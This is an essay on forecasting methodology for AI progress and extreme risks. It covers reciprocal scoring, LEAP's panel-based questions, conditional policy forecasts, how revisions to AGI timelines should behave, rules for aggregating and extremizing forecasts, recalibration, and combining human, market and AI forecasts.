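Nassim Taleb and others called the use of superforecasting to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether selecting and training forecasters improves estimates of such risks, and that any benefit probably shrinks as events become rarer. But governments can't prepare for every threat, and any decision about which to prepare for implies a judgement of how likely each one is. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to assess these judgements without waiting for outcomes.

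### Paying forecasters to predict one another

For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into groups that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to research the question and answer honestly has good reason to do the same.

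People can also win by agreeing on a poor answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can say zero without any effort, find 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on their answers matching, they can win it with any of the three figures. The low-effort answers stop winning if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same figure. The second condition looks doubtful for AI catastrophe, because months of debate on it barely brought forecasters closer together.

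Forecasters who think the other group is biased also have a reason to misreport. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care partly about being right and partly about the prize, and their best report is a weighted average:

report = (*a* × own estimate + *b* × others' expected answer) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the weight on being right and *b* is the weight on the prize. Suppose an expert believes AI has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, expects the other group to say 2%, and weights the prize four times as heavily as being right. The expert's best report is then (12 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody would expect bias from a group with a strong record, but no group has a record on AI catastrophes.

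To test the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to compete on accuracy, to compete on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or to receive no score. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. Lower values are better.

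| Group | Error of central estimates | Error over the full range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters, scored on outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central estimates. Over the full range it did slightly but significantly worse, and this shortfall matters more for rare events. The superforecasters could also win prizes for predicting the outcomes, so the participants were probably aiming at answers tied to real events. That tie is missing when two groups predict each other's forecasts for 2100.

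A second study shows how both groups can be wrong in the same direction. In summer 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast of total deaths without new policies was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

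Nobody can check most of the policy forecasts directly. Later research supported the teams' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, but the orders in those studies were often less strict than the ones the teams considered. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

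### What share of the panel will say "rapid"?

Organisers can also let a future panel settle a question, as LEAP did with three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. The forum writer titotal, following up a problem another reader had spotted, pointed out that the organisers had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

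An expert's forecast of the panel's share can differ considerably from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring because it penalises the squared error. Reading that 30% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate it by half. If LEAP penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two shares.

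The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as a share of panellists. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. Panellists also had no "none of these" option, so those who expected less progress than even the slow scenario described still had to assign their predicted votes somewhere. A vote for a scenario therefore doesn't mean that everything in it will happen.

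The institute chose this design because it wanted a question it could score in 2030 and because it trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. titotal suggested asking two questions, one about the expert's own probability and another about the panel's verdict. Only the answer to the second can be scored.

LEAP's forecast of AGI also depends on the judgement of a future panel. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by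 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people, but the late 2050s is a better estimate than 2050 of the even-odds date for AGI on LEAP's definition.

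### Nearer questions and older forecasts

Organisers can test someone who makes a forecast for 2050 by scoring them on a related question that resolves in 2027, but the 2027 answer has to be evidence about the 2050 outcome. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using forecasters' predictions of one another's judgements for this problem too, including judgements about which questions would be most informative.

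A simpler way to establish the link is to ask forecasters how each possible answer to the short-term question would change their distant forecast. For example, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Whether such fast progress should bring an expert's AGI date forward depends on how that expert thinks progress on these tasks relates to AGI.

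Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that the figure will pass four hours in 2026, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Together these answers imply a 32% chance of AGI by 2040. If the expert has separately said 50%, the answers can't all be right, and the organiser can point this out the same day. If the figure passes four hours and the expert stays at 32%, the organiser can ask what other news cancelled out the expected rise to 60%. Answers that pass these checks can still be wrong.

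Forecasts made decades ago provide some direct evidence on how accuracy declines over longer time horizons, but most are hard to use. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* found that forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. One exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored probabilities that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 people gave in 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

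Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Most of the advantage came from better discrimination. When forecasting whether countries' borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, which is not a significant difference. Forecasts on both subjects became less accurate as the time horizon lengthened, and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Even so, the specialists on each subject beat a rule that used hindsight to give every question the true base rate.

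The study shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be informative, but it offers limited reassurance about AI forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and the study counts two of them twice because people forecast them in both 1988 and 1997. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

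Forecasters also had to choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. So the results can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The steps also hide mistakes in adding up risk over time. A steady 1% chance each year amounts to about 63% over a century, but people who average the yearly risks instead of combining them will say 1%.

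### What a policy causes

A conditional forecast describes what is likely to follow if a government adopts a policy, which can be very different from what the policy would cause. Karger and colleagues use the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate even while believing that mandates save lives.

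The same problem arises with a law that requires AI developers to hold a licence. In this example, which uses invented figures, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government passes the law | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious AI accident without the law | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a serious AI accident with the law | 20% | 4% |

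Suppose a law would cut the risk of an accident by a third, whether AI progress is fast or slow. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still give an 18% chance of an accident if the government passes the law and 13% if it doesn't, because the government mostly passes it when progress is fast and accidents are more likely. A minister who compared the two forecasts would conclude that the law was harmful. But passing it in every case, rather than never, would reduce the overall risk from 18% to 12%.

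Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else is as it is today. Forecasters then have no reason to wonder what led the government to act. The difference between this forecast and their ordinary one is their estimate of the policy's effect. Outcomes can't be used to score that estimate, so Karger and colleagues also use reciprocal scoring, which brings back the risk of shared bias.

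According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI forecasters can distinguish the two kinds of question. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure what the decision caused. An earlier test by the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The game can reveal forecasters who confuse the two, but doing well in it won't prove that a forecaster understands the effects of AI regulation.

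### What revisions can reveal

Forecasters who expect to say 60% next month already have a reason to say 60% today. A calibrated forecaster's current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each is. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) similarly states that people who update correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update.

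The rule concerns the size of revisions as well as their direction. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance might have a 90% chance of lowering that to 18% next month and a 10% chance of raising it to 38%. The average is still 20%, although most revisions will be downward. Counting how many forecasts rose and fell can therefore mislead.

An organiser can also check whether one revision predicts the next. If increases tend to follow increases, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to news, and if decreases tend to follow increases, the forecaster is probably overreacting. This check needs a long record, because with only a dozen pairs of successive revisions, a correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6 could arise by chance even if the revisions were unrelated.

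Median arrival dates need different treatment, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2046 and considers each of those 20 years equally likely. The median is the end of 2036. If 2027 passes without AGI and nothing else changes, 19 years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2037. If a forecaster instead gives AGI a steady 10% chance each year, the median always stays between six and seven years away. A forecast can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if its median date keeps moving later.

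A calibrated forecaster's median should on average move later while AGI has not arrived. Encouraging news can move it earlier, but a long series of earlier dates requires repeated encouraging surprises. The exact rule applies to probabilities for a fixed year, such as the chance of AGI by 2040, so organisers who want to run this test should collect those as well as medians.

### Why AGI dates keep moving earlier

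The dates in several well-known forecasts of advanced AI have moved much earlier. AI researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023. It also reports that Metaculus forecasts of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

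The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, has revised its dates in both directions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario and put AGI between 2029 and 2032. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

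A much bigger change followed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Previous date | Latest date |
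|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| LEAP's median expert | Agreement among most panellists that AGI exists | Not asked | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus | AGI, including a robotics test | About 50 years away | About five years away (2025) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |
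| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Even chance before 2029, on its earliest forecast (August 2026) | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |

The rows describe different events, so they should not be averaged. An AI system could replace AI researchers well before it could do every physical job, or before most of a panel agreed that it was AGI. Metaculus's definition is hard to place in this order because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, its robotics test could delay AGI, while its lack of any test of long projects or new scientific insights could bring AGI forward.

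Since forecast dates should tend to drift later, such large shifts toward earlier dates suggest that many past forecasts were too cautious. Checkable forecasts also suggest this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

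Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, more directly accuses people of miscalibration. Many people revised their forecast dates in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In Zvi's view, the report largely confirmed what AI companies had already been saying, so people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. If so, those revisions were predictable, though that is much easier to say in hindsight.

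The shared cause also makes the run of revisions to earlier dates weaker evidence than it looks. Ten forecasters who each had an independent, even chance of moving earlier or later would all move earlier only once in 1,024 times, but ten reacting to the same report could all do so half the time. Some experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten regard the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error, which a calibrated group could make once.

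Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later since 2023. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares forecasts from people who published at least two. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 most moved them later, as did the Metaculus crowd. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The chart combines different definitions of AGI, and some of the ranges it shows for people's forecasts are guesses.

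Forecasts can also shift because different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind. The 2022 and 2023 surveys sampled different researchers, and 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus crowd attracts people unusually interested in AI. LEAP can avoid this problem by surveying the same people again. In 2025 and again in 2026, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions are in the same direction as those to the AGI dates but far less dramatic, and two surveys aren't enough to show whether they were predictable.

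The AI Futures Project's November revision comes closer to scoring a forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's estimate. One such miss suggests that the model was too cautious but doesn't prove it. The size of the miss is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were only 1.3 times its past rate, or as much as three times.

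Anyone who thinks that today's AGI dates are still predictably late can test that belief without waiting for AGI. They can record a prediction of the probability LEAP's experts will give next year for AGI by 2040, and organisers can score it when the survey comes out. If people can predict the direction and size of the panel's revisions for several years running, not just after one surprising report, the panel is reacting too slowly. A client would then have reason to adjust its forecasts before the panel does.

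## Combining forecasts and reporting the result

A client may have several probabilities for the same question, from a panel, a market price and a few AI systems, and need a single one. The rule for combining them can change the answer a great deal, so the organiser should choose it before seeing the forecasts.

### Four ways to combine three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give a 10%, 25% and 40% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of 2027. The mean and the median are both 25%. If the third forecaster had said 90%, the mean would be 42%, but the median would still be 25%. The median therefore limits the effect of an extreme forecast, whether that forecast is careless or well informed.

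Another rule averages the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and converts the average back into a probability. Log-odds are zero at 50% and negative below it. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as big as a change from 50% to 67%. Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, which pushes the combined probability away from 50%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
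| Mean | (10 + 25 + 40) / 3 | 25% |
| Median | Middle answer | 25% |
| Average of log-odds | Average of −2.20, −1.10 and −0.41 is −1.23 | 23% |
| Extremizing by 1.5 | 1.5 × −1.23 = −1.85 | 14% |

The median is most useful when some answers are careless. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) scored the median and the mean of people's forecasts on ForecastBench questions. For members of the public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159 (lower is better). For superforecasters, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112.

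Averaging log-odds gives very small probabilities a lot of influence. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The mean of these figures is 10%, but the log-odds average is 1.7%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the plain mean when you have two expert opinions and don't know which to trust. If each group is equally likely to be right, the chance is 10%. A client should see both groups' figures here, because a single number would mostly reflect the choice of averaging method.

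### Why push a forecast away from 50%?

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains extremizing with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If both see heads, their average is still two-thirds, but anyone who knew about both flips would say three-quarters. Getting from two-thirds to three-quarters takes an extremizing factor of about 1.6.

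*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) contrasts separate and overlapping evidence. If both experts had seen the same coin flip, two-thirds would have been the right combined forecast, and extremizing would have made it worse. Forecasters of AI progress mostly read the same model announcements and benchmark results, so their evidence overlaps heavily. Delphi feedback increases the overlap, which makes extremizing harder to justify for a panel's last round than for its first.

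Random error is another reason to extremize a mean. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that errors can move a forecast near 0% or 100% further towards the middle than towards the extreme. Suppose three people would all say 95% if they made no errors, but one says 72%, one says 95% and one says 99.3%. Their mean is 89%. The median and the log-odds average are both 95%, so an organiser who uses either of those doesn't need to extremize for this reason.

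Most formulas push the average forecast away from 50%, which only makes sense if forecasters would start at 50% without any evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of an average forecast of 30% for rain in a place where it rains on 20% of days. The forecasters evidently have reasons to think rain is more likely than usual, so their combined forecast should go up. With a factor of 1.5, pushing away from 50% gives 22%, while pushing away from 20% gives 36%. If tests like the one in the table were passed only 10% of the time, the three forecasts there would combine to 32% instead of 14%. Few AI milestones have an agreed base rate, so the organiser may not know which way to push the average.

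*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that moving a combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. But such theories generally assume that each forecaster is well calibrated. The XPT's superforecasters, who gave a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that AI later reached, probably weren't well calibrated about AI. Extremizing by 1.5 would have turned their 9.3% into about 3% and worsened their Brier score on that question from 0.82 to 0.94. When forecasters agree, the formula pushes their combined forecast further from 50%, as if each had separate evidence, even if they are all making the same mistake.

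Organisers can estimate the factor from past forecasts, as Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) did in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* with data from more than 1,300 experts. Alur and colleagues found that a factor of 1.72 worked best for the superforecasters on ForecastBench. But ForecastBench covers many subjects, and on the MATH question that factor would have lowered a 9.3% forecast to 2%.

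### Correcting a group for its past errors

Recalibration adjusts a group's forecasts using its track record. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks academic experts about threats to US democracy. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Little, checked the experts' forecasts for 69 harmful events. The experts gave these events a 45% chance on average, but only 22% happened.

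To correct the forecasts, Little fitted a smooth curve to the median forecasts and outcomes. The curve turns 50% into 14% and 70% into 41%, but barely changes the highest forecasts. Subtracting 23 points from every forecast would have been a poor correction, because only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%.

The correction improved the median forecast's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. The uncorrected median scored no better than giving every event a 22% chance, the share that turned out to happen. The experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but their pessimism offset this in the uncorrected score. The gain will probably be smaller on new events, because Little appears to have fitted and tested the curve on the same 69 events.

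A correction can also go out of date. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) applied the curve to events in President Trump's second term, including whether senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president before 2027. The corrected forecast was 41%, which implies an original figure of about 70%, and Metaculus forecasters said 67%. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) lists this event as having happened, so the experts would have done better on this question without the correction. This doesn't show that the curve has stopped working, because events that don't happen would support it but can't be counted until the end of the year.

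In July 2026, Bright Line Watch also asked experts what would happen if certain threats came true, such as a losing candidate refusing to concede. It suspected that these forecasts were too pessimistic too, but did not correct them because it had no record of how accurate forecasts of that type had been.

### When to correct AI forecasts upward

Correcting AI forecasts for past underestimates is justified under similar conditions. The past forecasts should come from the same panel, or one recruited in the same way, and cover the same kind of question over the same period ahead. They should also include questions where the milestone wasn't reached by the deadline. Suppose that by 2030 LEAP has 60 resolved forecasts of benchmark scores three years ahead, made in several different years, and 45 of the results were above the median forecast. LEAP could fit a correction to half of them, test it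 on the rest and, if it worked, apply it to new three-year benchmark forecasts, but it would have no reason to apply it to forecasts about driverless taxis.

Corrections improve forecasts less when organisers fit them to one set of questions and apply them to another. Alur and colleagues corrected their AI system's forecasts, which tended to stay too close to 50%. The correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071 when they fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark, but only to 0.1104, about half the gain, when they fitted it to a different set of questions.

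Correcting forecasts for one surprising result can make them less accurate. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 62%, and the result was 82%. If an organiser had raised the survey's other benchmark forecasts by the same amount in log-odds, FrontierMath would have gone from 40% to 65%, but the result was 40.7%. SWE-bench Verified would have gone from 88% to 95%, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI similarly doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change much because of the SWE-bench Verified miss, which may have been chance.

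Forecasters also learn from their own mistakes. In November 2026, many people moved their AGI forecasts earlier, so an organiser who now adds a correction based on the errors of 2022 may be correcting for errors that forecasters have already taken into account.

The one-year forecasts for 2025 were too high on some questions and too low on others, so they don't justify a general upward correction. The case for correcting upward is stronger for benchmark forecasts made several years ahead. Until more deadlines pass, though, an organiser who corrects those forecasts should publish the originals next to the corrected ones.

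### Adding markets and AI systems

Combining sources helps most when they are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading AI models make very similar forecasts, so adding more of them to a combined forecast helps little. xAI's Grok 4 improved the combined forecast more than most models did because its forecasts were less like the others'. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one whose forecasts resemble the group's.

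Tests of combining AI forecasts with market prices have had mixed results, as the Brier scores in the table show.

| Test | AI alone | Market alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 forecasts on actively traded markets (Alur and colleagues) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench (Alur and colleagues) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Average of four AI models, with 80% of the weight on the market (*ForecastGym*) | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

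In the first test, the best combination gave the AI system about a third of the weight, so its forecasts evidently contained information that the market price did not. In the second, the AI system was so much more accurate than the market that adding the market price made its forecasts worse. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market was far more accurate, and giving the AI models even a small weight made the combined forecast slightly worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that the average of several AI models scored about twice as badly as a prediction market. An organiser therefore needs each source's track record on similar questions before deciding how much weight to give it.

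Combining human and AI forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to forecast the success of new ventures, averaging the best human's forecasts with the best AI model's was less accurate than using the model's alone. People may gain more from consulting an AI system before they forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered study in which this made people more accurate, even when researchers had told the AI to be overconfident.

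When sources disagree widely, the organiser should find out why before averaging them. Bright Line Watch compared Metaculus with three AI forecasters on whether a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. The Metaculus forecast was 7% and the AI forecasts were 24%, 99% and 100%, so the mean of all four was 58%. But the two highest forecasts came from systems that had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress, and the question resolved "yes".

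On another question, about whether states would repeal laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics, Metaculus forecast 3% and the AI systems forecast 5%, 61% and 98%. The high forecasts treated existing evidence as enough to settle the question, but Bright Line Watch did not think it was. Averaging would have mixed forecasts about events with disagreement about the rule for resolving the question.

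Alur and colleagues automated this kind of check. They had an AI "supervisor" look for disagreements among ten AI forecasts and search for facts to settle them. Its Brier score was 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain mean. A supervisor that weighed the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, so the improvement seems to have come from looking up the disputed facts.

### A checklist for a published AI forecast

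Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a published forecast. The table applies them to the AI Digest survey's forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

| Question | The revenue forecast |
|---|---|
| Who made it? | 421 survey respondents, mostly people who followed AI closely; the $16 billion is their median |
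| When? | Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, but with a starting revenue figure from August 2024 |
| What was the exact wording? | "Annualised" revenue, meaning the current rate scaled up to a year, which is easy to confuse with the year's total |
| What settles it? | Estimates of revenue at companies that were not listed on a stock market, so the choice of source matters |
| What is the spread or uncertainty? | Epoch AI's table of results gives only the median |
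| What is the record on similar questions? | None published for this group |
| How does it compare with a trend? | 3.4 times the starting figure supplied, but only 2.5 times the actual figure for the end of 2024 |

The wording probably caused little of the error. Epoch AI read respondents' 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.

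The old starting figure was a bigger problem. If respondents had expected the same 3.4-fold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, their forecast would have been about $22 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which respondents could not have predicted by using the checklist.

A careful report in January 2025 could have put the result like this: "The median forecast of 421 people who follow AI closely is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The middle half of their answers runs from [low] to [high]. This group has no track record of forecasting revenue. We gave them a starting figure from August, and revenue has grown since, so their forecast may be too low."
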